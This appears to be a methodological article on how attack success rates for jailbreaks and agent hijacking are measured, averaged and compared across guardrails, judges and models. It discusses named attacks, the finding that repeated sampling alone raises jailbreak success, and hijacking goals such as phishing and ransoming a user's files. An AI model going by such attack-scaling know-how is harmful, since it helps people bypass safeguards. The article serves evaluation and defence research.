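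A reader can't use the formula to convert one kind of published rate into the other, because $p$ varies between requests. Suppose two models each have an average success rate of 20% for a single attempt. If attacks on the first model always succeed for a fifth of the requests and never for the rest, its rate after 49 attempts is still 20%. If every attempt on the second model has a 20% chance of success, whatever the request, its rate after 49 attempts is almost 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found something similar when they varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The single-attempt rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the rate for at least one success in 49 attempts climbed because the success probability for many requests rose slightly from practically zero.

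Conversion is possible for someone who knows how many attempts succeeded on each request. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fit a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) to those counts. If $r_n$ is the share of requests on which an attack succeeds within $n$ attempts, they estimate the share for a larger number $N$ as

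$$r_N \approx 1-(1-r_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a},$$

where $a$ comes from the fitted curve. Starting from 60% at 100 attempts, the estimate for 1,000 attempts is 84% if $a$ is 0.4 but only 68% if $a$ is 0.1. A single published ASR gives no information about $a$. With the counts, Feng and colleagues' estimates for 1,000 attempts were off by less than two points on average, against 12 for a simpler method. They also found that the number of attempts can change a ranking. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another with a single attempt and better with 15.

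Repetition can be a strong attack by itself. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks, each with about 50 attempts per request, against a baseline in which they sent every request once and unmodified. The baseline success rate for Llama 2 7B Chat was 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests 50 times each at a high temperature, and the success rate reached 0.83. The best jailbreak in the earlier study scored 0.88 on that model, and most scored below 0.6. The two teams used different judges, so these figures aren't strictly comparable either. Still, much of what the jailbreaks seemed to add may have come from the extra attempts. The same doubt applies when a defence paper reports 30% for plain requests sent once and 80% for a jailbreak with 50 attempts.

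Many of the 160 requests were barely harmful, so the 0.83 doesn't mean that the model gave out dangerous material on 83% of harmful requests. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's usage policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. The jailbreaks can still be compared with each other because all were tested on the same requests, but their success rates are poor measures of safety.

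### Mistakes by the judge

Two ASRs can also differ because the judge makes different mistakes about each system. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real successes that the judge recognises. Let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. (This is a property of the judge, unlike the false positive rate of a guardrail, which concerns harmless requests.) With one attempt per request, the expected result is

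$$E(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally vulnerable systems. The true attack success rate is 0.5 for both, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, yet the expected measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. These figures imply that the judge has a true positive rate of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16 on the first system, and rates of 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. The measured rates differ because the judge misses more successes on the first system and raises more false alarms on the second.

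If a judge had the same error rates for both systems, the measured difference would be the true difference multiplied by $(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$. Any judge that does better than chance would shrink the gap without reversing the order. Error rates that differ between the systems can distort the comparison, especially for strong defences, where nearly every response is a failed attack that the judge could count as a success. With the error rates from the example, two defences that each stop 99% of attacks would have measured attack success rates of about 17% and 31%.

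#### How much real judges disagree

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight evaluators to the same 1,040 responses, half from Llama-2-7B-chat and half from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all produced under the GCG attack. One of the researchers also labelled every response by hand. The evaluators' success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Six of the eight gave the two models success rates within one percentage point of each other, but the other two gave opposite results on which model was safer. The counts below are calculated from the published figures.

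| | Llama-2 ASR | Llama-3 ASR | Real successes recognised | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 17 of 22 (Llama-2), 10 of 26 (Llama-3) | 6 (Llama-2), 0 (Llama-3) |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 7 of 22 (Llama-2), 6 of 26 (Llama-3) | 11 (Llama-2), 34 (Llama-3) |

The HarmBench classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful responses, mostly missed Llama-3's answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI's moderation tool checks only the response, and most of its false alarms for Llama-3 were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The human labels come from one person, and the classifier's gap between the models wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. All eight evaluators gave another attack a far higher success rate than GCG, with gaps of 58 to 91 points.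 A difference that large persists when the evaluator changes, but one of three or four points may not.

Error rates also vary between attack types, which affects averages more directly. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) examined Garak, a program that runs a library of attacks against a model, and compared Garak's own evaluators with a language-model judge on identical responses. The two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. The researchers then used another model as a reference, after checking that it matched human labels on 93% of 200 samples. The language-model judge matched this reference on 89% of responses in the 22 categories and Garak's evaluators matched it on 72%, but Garak's evaluators did better in four categories. Using one judge for every column would therefore not make every column equally accurate.

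Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, compared two popular judges on more than five million responses. The judges' success rates differed by up to 25 percentage points for particular attacks and up to 24 for particular models. They also re-examined a comparison of two commercial models on 313 harmful requests, estimating some of the results from a published chart. An automated judge had rated about 87.5% of responses from OpenAI's o1 as safe, against 78.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Human reviewers rated 92% of o1's responses and 90% of Claude's as safe, a difference that chance could easily produce.

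A defence can change a judge's error rates too, because it changes what the model writes. Beyer and colleagues cite evidence that a judge raised more false alarms for models with a defence called circuit breakers than for undefended ones. They recommend that anyone proposing a new attack or defence check about 100 judgements by hand.

In the most pessimistic assessment, *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) concluded from 6,642 human labels that judges do only slightly better than a coin flip in adversarial tests. However, they labelled only responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, which leaves out the plain refusals that are easy to judge. By their counts, 1,437 of the labelled responses (22%) really were harmful, although the paper prints 78%. In Wan and colleagues' test, all eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, but 39 of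 the 48 real successes were among the remaining 112. Judges seem reliable on most responses, but not on the few that determine a low ASR.

#### More attempts, more false alarms

False alarms build up over repeated attempts, just as they do over the attacks in a union rate. The HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged 0.6% of the failed attacks in Wan and colleagues' test. If its mistakes were independent, an attack that never works would appear to succeed on about 26% of requests after 50 attempts and 91% after 392. Real mistakes tend to recur on similar responses, so the effect is probably smaller, but it can still change a ranking. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, an attack that relies on heavy sampling had the highest ASR before they corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

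Their correction multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision, which is the share of its "successful" verdicts that are right. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, recommends the same step for judges that flag too much, but also shows its limits. Human labellers judged about 45% of the 596 responses in Gao's test harmful. Given Gao's precision and recall figures, the four judges would have reported about 53%, 36%, 8% and 3%. Multiplying by precision lowers the 53% to 44%, close to the human figure, but leaves the 8% at about 8% because that judge's main error was missing real harm. The three worst results came from small models with an untuned prompt, so better judges may miss less.

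Precision has another drawback for defence papers, since it falls as successes become rarer. A judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05 has a precision of 95% when half of the attacks succeed, but only 15% when one in a hundred does. A team can't measure precision on an undefended model and apply it to a defended one. It would be better to estimate both error rates for each defence and solve the earlier equation for the true rate:

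$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

### One attack with many settings

Two papers can also report very different rates for the same named attack because they ran it with different settings. In the test on Mistral-7B that gave a union rate of 88%, Maple and colleagues ran three versions of a jailbreak with three rounds of refinement each. They also tried each version with one round and with two. Over all nine settings, the success rate ranged from 17% to 69%, with a mean of 39.7%. They propose a variant sensitivity measure to show how far the best setting is from a typical one:

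$$\text{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}} = \frac{69 - 39.7}{69} \approx 0.425.$$

The measure is 0 if every setting does equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many settings works. They pair it with union coverage, the union rate over the settings of one attack. An author could therefore defend reporting 39.7%, 69% or 88% in the same table cell. Maple and colleagues ran another jailbreak on the same model in 36 settings, and the mean was 15.9%, the best 81% and the union 100%.

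An average over attack types is hard to interpret if some cells give the best result from many settings and others give the result from a single default setting. Attacks run only at their default settings would look weak merely because nobody had tuned them.

Variant sensitivity depends heavily on which settings the tester includes. If the number of rounds is fixed at three, the mean for the first jailbreak is 59% and the VSM is about 0.14. Most of the 0.425 therefore comes from the number of rounds, which is part of the attacker's budget, rather than from the choice of version. A tester could also raise the VSM without changing the threat by adding settings that hardly ever work. Maple and colleagues ask authors to list every setting they tried, and neither of their measures means much without that list.

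Some settings are so minor that authors may not think of them as choices. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in several ways that a careful researcher might use, varying details such as how the software marks the start and end of each message. The success rates ranged from 71% to 85%, but leaving out the standing instructions that normally precede a conversation lowered the rate to 47%. The inference engine is another such setting.

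### Success once and success every time

Most tests count an attack as successful after one harmful verdict. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) instead requires the judge to return a harmful verdict in all $k$ evaluations. If the evaluations are independent and each returns a harmful verdict with probability $p$, the probability that all of them do is $p^k$, whereas the probability that at least one does is $1-(1-p)^k$. For $p = 0.5$ and $k = 10$, these are 0.1% and 99.9%.

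Using ten verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. One attack's rate fell from 96% to 80%, for example. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

This drop came from the judge's inconsistency, though it could be mistaken for evidence that jailbreaks work only some of the time. It disappeared when Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero, which makes the judge give the same verdict on the same response. For one attack, the ten-verdict rate was 86% at zero and 32% at the highest judge temperature. The paper's introduction describes a high judge temperature as inflating success rates, but the detailed results show a fall. The exact figures are uncertain because the paper mentions a test set of ten prompts in one place and 1,000 in another.

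Monteuuis and colleagues regard the one-verdict rate as inflated, and it is, because some harmless responses get a harmful verdict by chance. But the ten-verdict rule excludes too many truly harmful responses. If a judge recognises a truly harmful response 95% of the time, that response will be judged harmful in all ten evaluations only about 60% of the time. A majority vote would reduce the noise while excluding fewer of these responses. Neither a vote nor a temperature of zero would help with a judge that is consistently wrong.

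Requiring ten harmful responses from the model is a different test from requiring ten harmful verdicts on one response. The first would measure how reliably an attack works, which matters to an attacker with only one chance at a target.

### Mixed columns and possible repairs

Many tables combine success rates for static and adaptive attacks, which estimate different quantities. Suppose a paper reports a 50% success rate for each of three adaptive attacks and 5% for each of six static ones, an average of 20%. Adding six more static attacks with the same 5% rate lowers the average to 14%, even though the defence is no better.

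Adaptive attacks send different inputs to each defence, but the resulting success rates can still be comparable, provided the attackers have the same goals, knowledge and budget. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that identical procedures are neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement.

Success rates from different prompt sets are hard to compare because nobody has calibrated the sets' difficulty. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving students a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. If the translated requests in a table concern mild offences and the multi-turn conversations concern weapons, the two columns differ in subject as well as attack type. Beyer and colleagues found papers that used subsets of 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts from larger collections, often with little or no explanation of the selection.

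Attempt budgets are difficult to match because attacks use different resources. According to Beyer and colleagues, GCG's default settings need 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the model's calculation) per request, but only one full response from the target. Another attack, PAIR, needs far less computation but up to 60 responses. A limit on responses would therefore favour GCG, while a limit on computing time would favour PAIR. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at either the same budget or the same success rate.

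Some of these mismatches can be repaired after publication, if the authors kept detailed records. Lowering the number of attempts is the easiest repair. If $c$ of $K$ independent attempts succeeded on a request, the estimated chance of at least one success in a smaller number $b$ is

$$1 - \binom{K-c}{b}\Big/\binom{K}{b}.$$

If two of 50 attempts succeed, for example, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 36%. Averaging these chances over all requests gives the success rate for the smaller budget. If the attack learns from each attempt, the analyst would instead count only the first $b$ attempts.

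| Mismatch | Repair from saved records | When new runs are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Score the saved responses again with one judge and check a sample by hand | The authors kept only the verdicts, or stopped at the first response that the old judge accepted |
| Number of attempts | Reduce to a shared number, or extrapolate from the counts for each request | The attack adapts and the larger budget is the one of interest |
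| Attack settings | Recalculate the mean, best and union over the settings that both tests used | The tests have no settings in common |
| Prompt sets | Recalculate on the shared prompts | The tests share few or no prompts |
| Static and adaptive attacks | Give each group its own average | A defence has faced only static attacks |

Chouldechova and colleagues warn that repairs are often infeasible without very detailed logs, and they ran new experiments for their own case study because the existing data weren't enough. A reader who has only the published rates can usually compare defences only within one column of one paper, where the prompts, budget and judge are the same. Even there, a small difference could arise because the judge makes more mistakes when scoring one defence than another.

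## What averages hide in published results

The guardrail table published by Wang and colleagues lists the success rates of nine attacks on one chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, beside each guardrail's average. Readers can therefore see what the average leaves out, and can combine the rates in other ways to check whether the guardrails still rank in the same order.

### One table, several rankings

GuardReasoner (Pre), a model that reasons about each prompt before the chatbot answers, has the lowest published average attack success rate (ASR) of the guardrails, at 13.5%, compared with 23.7% when no guardrail is used. But X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack, still succeeded against it on 92% of requests. GradientCuff, which looks for warning signs in the chatbot's internal calculations, ranks fourth with an average of 14.8%, but its highest ASR against any single attack is 64%.

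The averages in the table below come from the paper, and each worst-attack rate is the highest rate in its row. The last three columns are new calculations from the paper's rates and prompt counts.

| Guardrail | Average | Worst attack | Pooled | Average without X-Teaming | Average without ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 91.0% | 16.1% | 15.2% | 23.8% |
| GuardReasoner (Pre) | 13.5% | 92.0% | 7.9% | 3.7% | 13.4% |
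| GuardReasoner (Post) | 14.1% | 95.0% | 8.2% | 4.0% | 14.6% |
| WildGuard (Pre) | 14.3% | 96.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% | 14.2% |
| GradientCuff | 14.8% | 64.0% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 15.2% |
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 91.0% | 10.7% | 7.0% | 15.6% |
| SmoothLLM | 30.3% | 89.3% | 33.0% | 23.5% | 23.0% |

Pooling lowers most of the figures because the 2,515 attack prompts were split unevenly among the nine attacks. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 jailbreaks shared online, 600 prompts for ActorAttack, another multi-turn attack, 315 requests in Bengali, and 100 prompts for each of the other six attacks. A pooled average gives the shared jailbreaks 40% of the weight and X-Teaming 4%, while the printed average gives each attack 11%. GuardReasoner (Pre) stopped all the shared jailbreaks. With pooling, the top four guardrails are only 18 successes apart, with between 199 and 217 each.

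X-Teaming alone accounts for three quarters of GuardReasoner (Pre)'s average. Without that column its average would be 3.7%, and GradientCuff would drop from fourth place to eighth. Giving X-Teaming more weight has the opposite effect. If it has weight $w$ and the other eight attacks share the rest equally, the two guardrails tie when

$$0.92w + 0.0365(1-w) = 0.64w + 0.0863(1-w),$$

which gives $w \approx 0.15$. The printed average uses 0.11. So anyone who expects attacks like X-Teaming to make up more than about 15% of the total should prefer GradientCuff, at least on success rates.

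The 1.3-point gap between the two averages could also be chance. If the prompts are independent, it is only about 1.3 standard errors, whereas the 28-point gap on X-Teaming is about five. Ranking by the average therefore relies on the weaker evidence and hides the better-supported difference on X-Teaming.

Averaging static and adaptive attacks separately shows that the two guardrails differ mainly on adaptive attacks. Across the six static attacks, which sent the same inputs to every guardrail, the average success rate was 4.2% against GuardReasoner (Pre) and 4.3% against GradientCuff. Across the three attacks that adapted to the guardrail, the averages were 32.0% and 35.7%. GradientCuff did much better against X-Teaming but much worse against the LLM-Fuzzer attack, which succeeded 36% of the time against it and 1% of the time against GuardReasoner (Pre).

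These results don't make GradientCuff the safer choice in general. Wang and colleagues repeated the tests on Vicuna-13B, a chatbot with weaker safety training, where X-Teaming succeeded 93% of the time against GradientCuff and 94% against GuardReasoner (Pre). The average success rates across all attacks were 41.1% and 15.6% respectively. They attribute GradientCuff's decline to its reliance on the internal signals of the model it protects. Teams running Llama-3 therefore face a trade-off between the two defences that teams running Vicuna don't.

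#### Why the union stays unknown

Six of the nine attacks started from the same 100 harmful instructions, so those six have a union rate, the share of instructions on which at least one of them succeeded. The paper doesn't report this rate, but its printed rates imply that it lies between 92% and 100% for GuardReasoner (Pre) and between 64% and 100% for GradientCuff.

These ranges overlap, so GradientCuff could have the higher union. X-Teaming failed against it on 36 instructions, and the other five attacks succeeded 54 times in total. If those successes covered at least 29 of the 36 instructions, GradientCuff's union would be above 92%. That would require unusually little overlap between the attacks. If the attacks succeeded independently, the unions would be about 93% for GuardReasoner (Pre) and 81% for GradientCuff, but readers can't confirm independence from the printed rates.

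### How far a single attack can move an average

SmoothLLM, which sends the chatbot several slightly altered copies of each prompt and takes a vote on the answers, has the worst average in the table, at 30.3%. This makes it look worse than having no guardrail. Wang and colleagues suggest that the method works mainly against attacks that append odd strings of characters to a request, and does little against others.

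SmoothLLM has a higher average attack success rate than no guardrail only because of ActorAttack, which succeeded 22.7% of the time without a guardrail and 89.3% of the time with SmoothLLM. Without ActorAttack, the average is 23.0% for SmoothLLM and 23.8% for no guardrail. Pooling all the prompts instead of averaging the rates for each attack makes SmoothLLM look worse, with double the undefended success rate, because ActorAttack's 600 prompts give it more weight.

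Wang and colleagues don't explain why adding a defence would almost quadruple an attack's success rate. The same jump appears on Vicuna (from 23.8% to 87.7%), so chance is not the reason. The way the test applied SmoothLLM to a whole conversation may have caused the increase. Hong, Wu and colleagues used only single-turn attacks in *Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025, revised 2026), where SmoothLLM lowered the mean success rate from 26.5% to 22.8% across six models. That result fits the recalculated figure better than the printed one. SmoothLLM is probably a weak defence against single-turn attacks rather than a harmful one, but its effect in long conversations needs another test.

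Printing the individual rates also lets readers catch mistakes. The printed average for undefended Vicuna is 64.9%, but the nine rates beside it average 62.3%, so either the average or one of the rates is wrong. GradSafe, a guardrail with an average of 63.9%, looks slightly better than no defence when compared with the printed average and slightly worse when compared with the recalculated one.

#### Leaving out one attack at a time

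Hong and colleagues ran 20 attacks against 11 models with nine defences, and checked whether their conclusions depended on single attacks. Even when attacks were grouped by type, removing one attack could reverse a comparison between averages. On models available only through an interface, attacks that rewrite or disguise a request had a success rate 2.3 points higher than the comparison group, but 1.7 points lower once CodeChameleon was removed. On models whose weights were available, attacks that use a second language model led by 3.9 points, but trailed by 2.0 points once GPTFUZZER was removed.

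In a table with one column per attack type, a column headed "optimised text" may contain the average of several attacks or the result of just one, and a different choice of attacks could reverse how the columns rank. Similarly, Hong and colleagues found that the ranking of defence types was unstable because some types had only one or two members.

But leaving out one attack at a time can also strengthen a conclusion. Hong and colleagues noticed that two types of attack often made the smaller models less harmful, apparently because the models failed to understand the rewritten requests. The pattern held whichever of the 15 attacks was left out, under two different judges.

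The smaller models also show that the average success rate over attacks can be lower than the success rate with no attack. Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the plain requests, but the mean over 16 attacks was 24.8%. A paper that reported only the mean would make the model look safer than it is, because an attacker could get the higher rate by sending the plain requests.

#### Large effects that cancel out

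An average can also stay nearly the same when a defence has large effects. RPO, one of the defences that Hong and colleagues tested, adds a tuned safety text to the prompt. Across 20 attacks and five models, it raised the mean attack success rate from 37.9% to 41.2%. A reader would conclude that RPO does little or is slightly harmful.

RPO lowered the success rates of two attacks by 36 points each and raised those of four others by 15 to 26 points. It turned a safe answer into a harmful one for 17.7% of prompts, so it must have done the reverse for about 14.5% to produce a net increase of only 3.2 points. The direction of the net change also depends on how answers are judged. Under a second judge, RPO lowered the mean success rate by 0.8 points, which could be due to chance, and under a crude check for refusals, by 2.0 points.

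An operator could act on the separate results, for example by finding out which requests RPO makes worse, but wouldn't know to do this from the average alone.

### A composite score built on averages

Wang and colleagues also rank the guardrails by a single score for security, cost and usefulness. It combines the mean ASR, the mean share of attack prompts that get past the guardrail, the added delay, the extra GPU memory, and the false positive rate on harmless prompts that look toxic. They rescale each measure so that the best of the 13 guardrails gets 1 and the worst gets 0:

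$$\text{score} = \frac{x_{\max}-x}{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}.$$

The composite is the plain mean of the five scores. The composites below are calculated from the rounded scores in the paper's chart.

| Guardrail | Mean ASR | Pass rate | Delay | Memory | False positives | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (1st) | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Llama Guard (Post) (2nd) | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
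| GradientCuff (5th) | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity Filter (9th) | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| GuardReasoner (Pre) (13th) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

Prompt Guard, a small, fast classifier made by Meta, comes first. It let through 94% to 100% of the prompts from five of the nine attacks, and those attacks succeeded about as often as with no guardrail, or slightly more. Nearly three quarters of its improvement in mean ASR comes from LLM-Fuzzer, which it stopped completely. Llama-3's own refusals keep the ASR low for several of the attacks that Prompt Guard misses. On Vicuna, which refuses less often, two of those attacks succeeded 57% and 77% of the time.

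GuardReasoner (Pre) has the lowest mean ASR but ranks last, even below Perplexity Filter, which gave no protection on average. Perplexity Filter is quick and rarely blocks harmless requests, and these strengths can make up for missing protection when scores are averaged. Wang and colleagues say that Prompt Guard may have gaps and that the right choice depends on the setting, but the ranking alone doesn't show this.

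#### Ranks that depend on who else competes

Rescaling makes each score depend on the best and worst guardrails in the test, so adding or removing a guardrail can reorder the others. A plain average of success rates doesn't have this problem.

SmoothLLM has the highest mean ASR, 30.3%, which sets the bottom of the ASR scale. If Wang and colleagues had left it out, the scale would run from 13.5% to only 23.9%. Llama Guard (Post), with a mean ASR of 22.5%, would then score 0.13 on that measure instead of 0.46. It would fall from second place to fourth, even though its own results would not change.

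Adding a guardrail to the comparison can change which one ranks first. Suppose a fourteenth guardrail had about ten times the longest delay in the test and middling results on everything else. All the existing guardrails would look fast by comparison. GradientCuff, one of the slowest, would rise from fifth place to first, with a composite score of about 0.85 against 0.83 for Prompt Guard. The two versions of GuardReasoner would gain even more, but their initial scores are too low for them to reach first place.

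The choice of security summary also affects the ranking here. Using the worst-attack rate instead of mean ASR would again put GradientCuff first, at about 0.73 against 0.70 for Prompt Guard.

On a fixed scale, a guardrail's score would not depend on which other guardrails it is compared with. For example, a delay of zero could always score 1 and a delay of two seconds could always score 0. Someone would still have to decide how much delay is worth a point of ASR. An operator who knows the longest acceptable delay and the highest acceptable false positive rate may not need a composite score. They can discard the guardrails that exceed either limit and compare the rest on security.

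### From the mean to the worst attack

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, use a composite that makes such compensation harder, and they calculate it twice. They tested seven defences, including their own, for models whose weights anyone can download. The five attacks all aim to stop a model from refusing harmful requests. The score is

$$(1-\text{harm}) \times \text{quality} \times \text{retained ability}.$$

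The composite score multiplies three factors, based on harm, quality and retained ability. Harm is a classifier's rating of the model's answers under attack. Quality is the lowest of three rates: how often the answers are coherent, how often they address the question, and how often the model accepts harmless requests. Retained ability is the share of the model's score on a general knowledge test that it keeps with the defence in place. Because the factors multiply, a high value on one can't make up for a near-zero value on another. On the smallest model, the defence LAT had a harm rating of 0.003, but it refused more than 85% of harmless requests, and its composite was 0.09.

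Brugere and colleagues calculate two versions of the composite, one using the average harm over the five attacks and the other using the most harmful attack on each model. The table gives the means over up to eight models and the losses calculated from those means.

| Defence | Composite, mean harm | Composite, worst attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.799 | 0.741 | 7% |
| RR | 0.563 | 0.323 | 43% |
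| ART | 0.556 | 0.403 | 28% |
| LAT | 0.517 | 0.215 | 58% |
| Booster | 0.474 | 0.225 | 53% |
| None | 0.469 | 0.170 | 64% |
| ReFAT | 0.391 | 0.230 | 41% |
| AMRA | 0.378 | 0.326 | 14% |

INSEP stays first, but the order below it changes. RR falls from second place to fourth. AMRA has the lowest score in the first version, lower than no defence, and the third highest in the second. (AMRA's means cover only seven of the eight models, so its exact position is uncertain.)

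LAT loses the most of any defence because its protection is so uneven. Its mean harm rating was 0.003 and 0.043 against two of the attacks, the best of the seven defences on both, but 0.436 and 0.506 against two others, and it ranked sixth against one of those. Brugere and colleagues point out that a study with a single attack would in effect rank the defences by its choice of attack. Leaving out just one of their five attacks swaps RR and ART in the ranking by mean, although the two were already almost level.

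The 7% loss is good evidence that INSEP protects evenly against these five attacks, but weaker evidence about attacks in general. Brugere and colleagues designed INSEP with one of the five in mind, and they didn't test an attacker who re-optimises against the defended model. Their worst case also covers only the single most effective attack, rather than counting every input on which at least one of the five succeeds.

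#### When the worst attack hides the differences

In Hong and colleagues' results for undefended models, the ranking also changes when models are compared on their worst attack instead of their average. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a mean attack success rate of 4.7% over 16 attacks and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had 9.2%, so GPT-5.2 looks about twice as safe. Their worst-attack rates were 41.8% for GPT-5.2 and 36.0% for Gemini, which puts Gemini ahead. But with about 100 prompts per attack, that 5.8-point gap is less than one standard error, so the data don't show that Gemini is safer against its worst attack, though they do remove the impression that GPT-5.2 is far ahead.

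The worst-attack rate can also hide useful differences between defences. In Wang and colleagues' table, 11 of the 13 guardrails have worst-attack rates between 91% and 97%, and gaps of that size could be chance. SmoothLLM has the second-lowest worst-attack rate but the highest average across attacks. Someone choosing between those 11 guardrails would learn more from their results on the other eight attacks.

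An even stricter summary would report only whether any attack ever succeeded. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute), describes a public contest to hijack AI agents, which are models that act on a user's behalf with tools such as e-mail. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models, and every model was hijacked at least once. All 13 would therefore get the same result under this summary, although the number of successful attacks differed sharply between them.

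New attacks can also greatly increase the maximum success rate. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, the strongest existing attack hijacked an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time on held-out tasks. A paper that covered only the existing attacks could have reported 11% as the worst case.

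### Successes that differ in gravity

So far every success has counted the same, but a hijacked agent can do anything from sending a pointless e-mail to emptying a file store. CAISI took five hijacking goals with an average success rate of 57%:

- sending a harmless e-mail to a stranger
- downloading and running a malicious program
- sending a stranger a login code
- sending a personalised phishing e-mail to everyone the user was due to meet that day
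- stealing and deleting the user's largest files and demanding a ransom

Success rates differed widely between the goals. Attacks often succeeded in running the malicious program, which was serious because it could make many other attacks possible. They succeeded less often in stealing the files, but CAISI argues that the damage would be too great to ignore. The 57% average shows neither fact, and it gives the harmless e-mail the same weight as the ransom.

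Averaging success rates across attack types can mislead a reader about a defence. Suppose an attack that sends a harmless e-mail succeeds 90% of the time and an attack that commits a theft succeeds 20% of the time, for an average of 55%. A defence that cut the e-mail attack to 2% and did nothing about the theft would bring the average down to 11%. All of the reported improvement would come from an attack that hardly matters.

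Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, tried to measure severity directly by grading each test run by the worst thing the agent did for the attacker. The scale runs from level 0 (nothing harmful) to level 6 (a chain of increasingly serious actions). Level 3 is an irreversible action that affects only the user, level 4 is an action that affects somebody else, and level 5 is an action that gives another person access to something.

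One of the defences, spotlighting, marks text that the agent shouldn't trust. With OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, it lowered the attack success rate from 48% to 40%, but the number of runs at levels 5 and 6 rose from one to three.

| | Level 0 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence (50 runs) | 15 | 4 | 30 | 0 | 1 | 48% |
| Spotlighting (50 runs) | 19 | 4 | 24 | 1 | 2 | 40% |

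The counts are too small to support Owiredu-Ashley's conclusion that the attacks that still succeeded became more dangerous. Even if spotlighting had no effect on the most severe outcomes, four such runs would split three to one or more unevenly about 62% of the time. The improvement in ASR is hardly better supported, since successes fell only from 24 to 20. Owiredu-Ashley acknowledges that the estimates at the top of the scale are based on few runs.

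The grading method is more useful than this result. It identified an action that served the attacker in 35 of the 50 undefended runs, whereas the benchmark's own check counted only 24 successes. Reports should give the number of runs at each level instead of averaging the grades. The mean level fell from 2.76 to 2.50 with spotlighting, which would again have hidden the rise at the highest levels. A mean also treats level 6 as twice as bad as level 3, which the definitions don't support.

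Averaging over models would also hide how much they differ. Without a defence, the other three models in the study took no harmful action in any run. The mean ASR over the four models is 12%, which comes entirely from one model and doesn't match the rate of any of them.

In a separate test on GPT-4o mini, removing dangerous tools from the agent cut the attack success rate from 40% to zero in 55 runs. In one of those runs, the agent still reached the attacker's address through a calendar invitation, but the benchmark checked only for an e-mail, so it recorded the attack as a failure.

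## How the overhead of a defence is defined and averaged

Overhead figures can mislead in much the same way as success rates. A reported overhead of 5% may mean 5% more latency or 5% more arithmetic operations, and these two figures can differ greatly for the same defence.

### What each measure counts

A chatbot writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The time to first token is how long the user waits before anything appears, and the time per token is the average gap after that. For a reply of $n$ tokens,

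$$\text{total time} = \text{time to first token} + (n-1)\times\text{time per token}.$$

Suppose an undefended chatbot shows its first token after 0.2 seconds and finishes after 3 seconds. A filter that checks the finished reply in 60 milliseconds raises the total time by 2%. But if the filter holds back the text until the check is over, the user sees nothing for 3.06 seconds.

| Measure | What it leaves out | Does it depend on the machine? |
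|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | How long the rest of the reply takes | Yes |
| Time per token | Checks before the reply starts or after it ends | Yes |
| Total time | When the user can start reading, and work done in parallel | Yes |
| Latency ratio (time with the defence divided by time without it) | The number of seconds | Usually |
| Throughput loss | How long any one request takes | Yes |
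| Peak memory | How long the work takes | Yes |
| Extra tokens or model calls | The size of the model that handles them | Mostly not |
| Arithmetic operations | Memory access, and steps that must wait for other steps | No |

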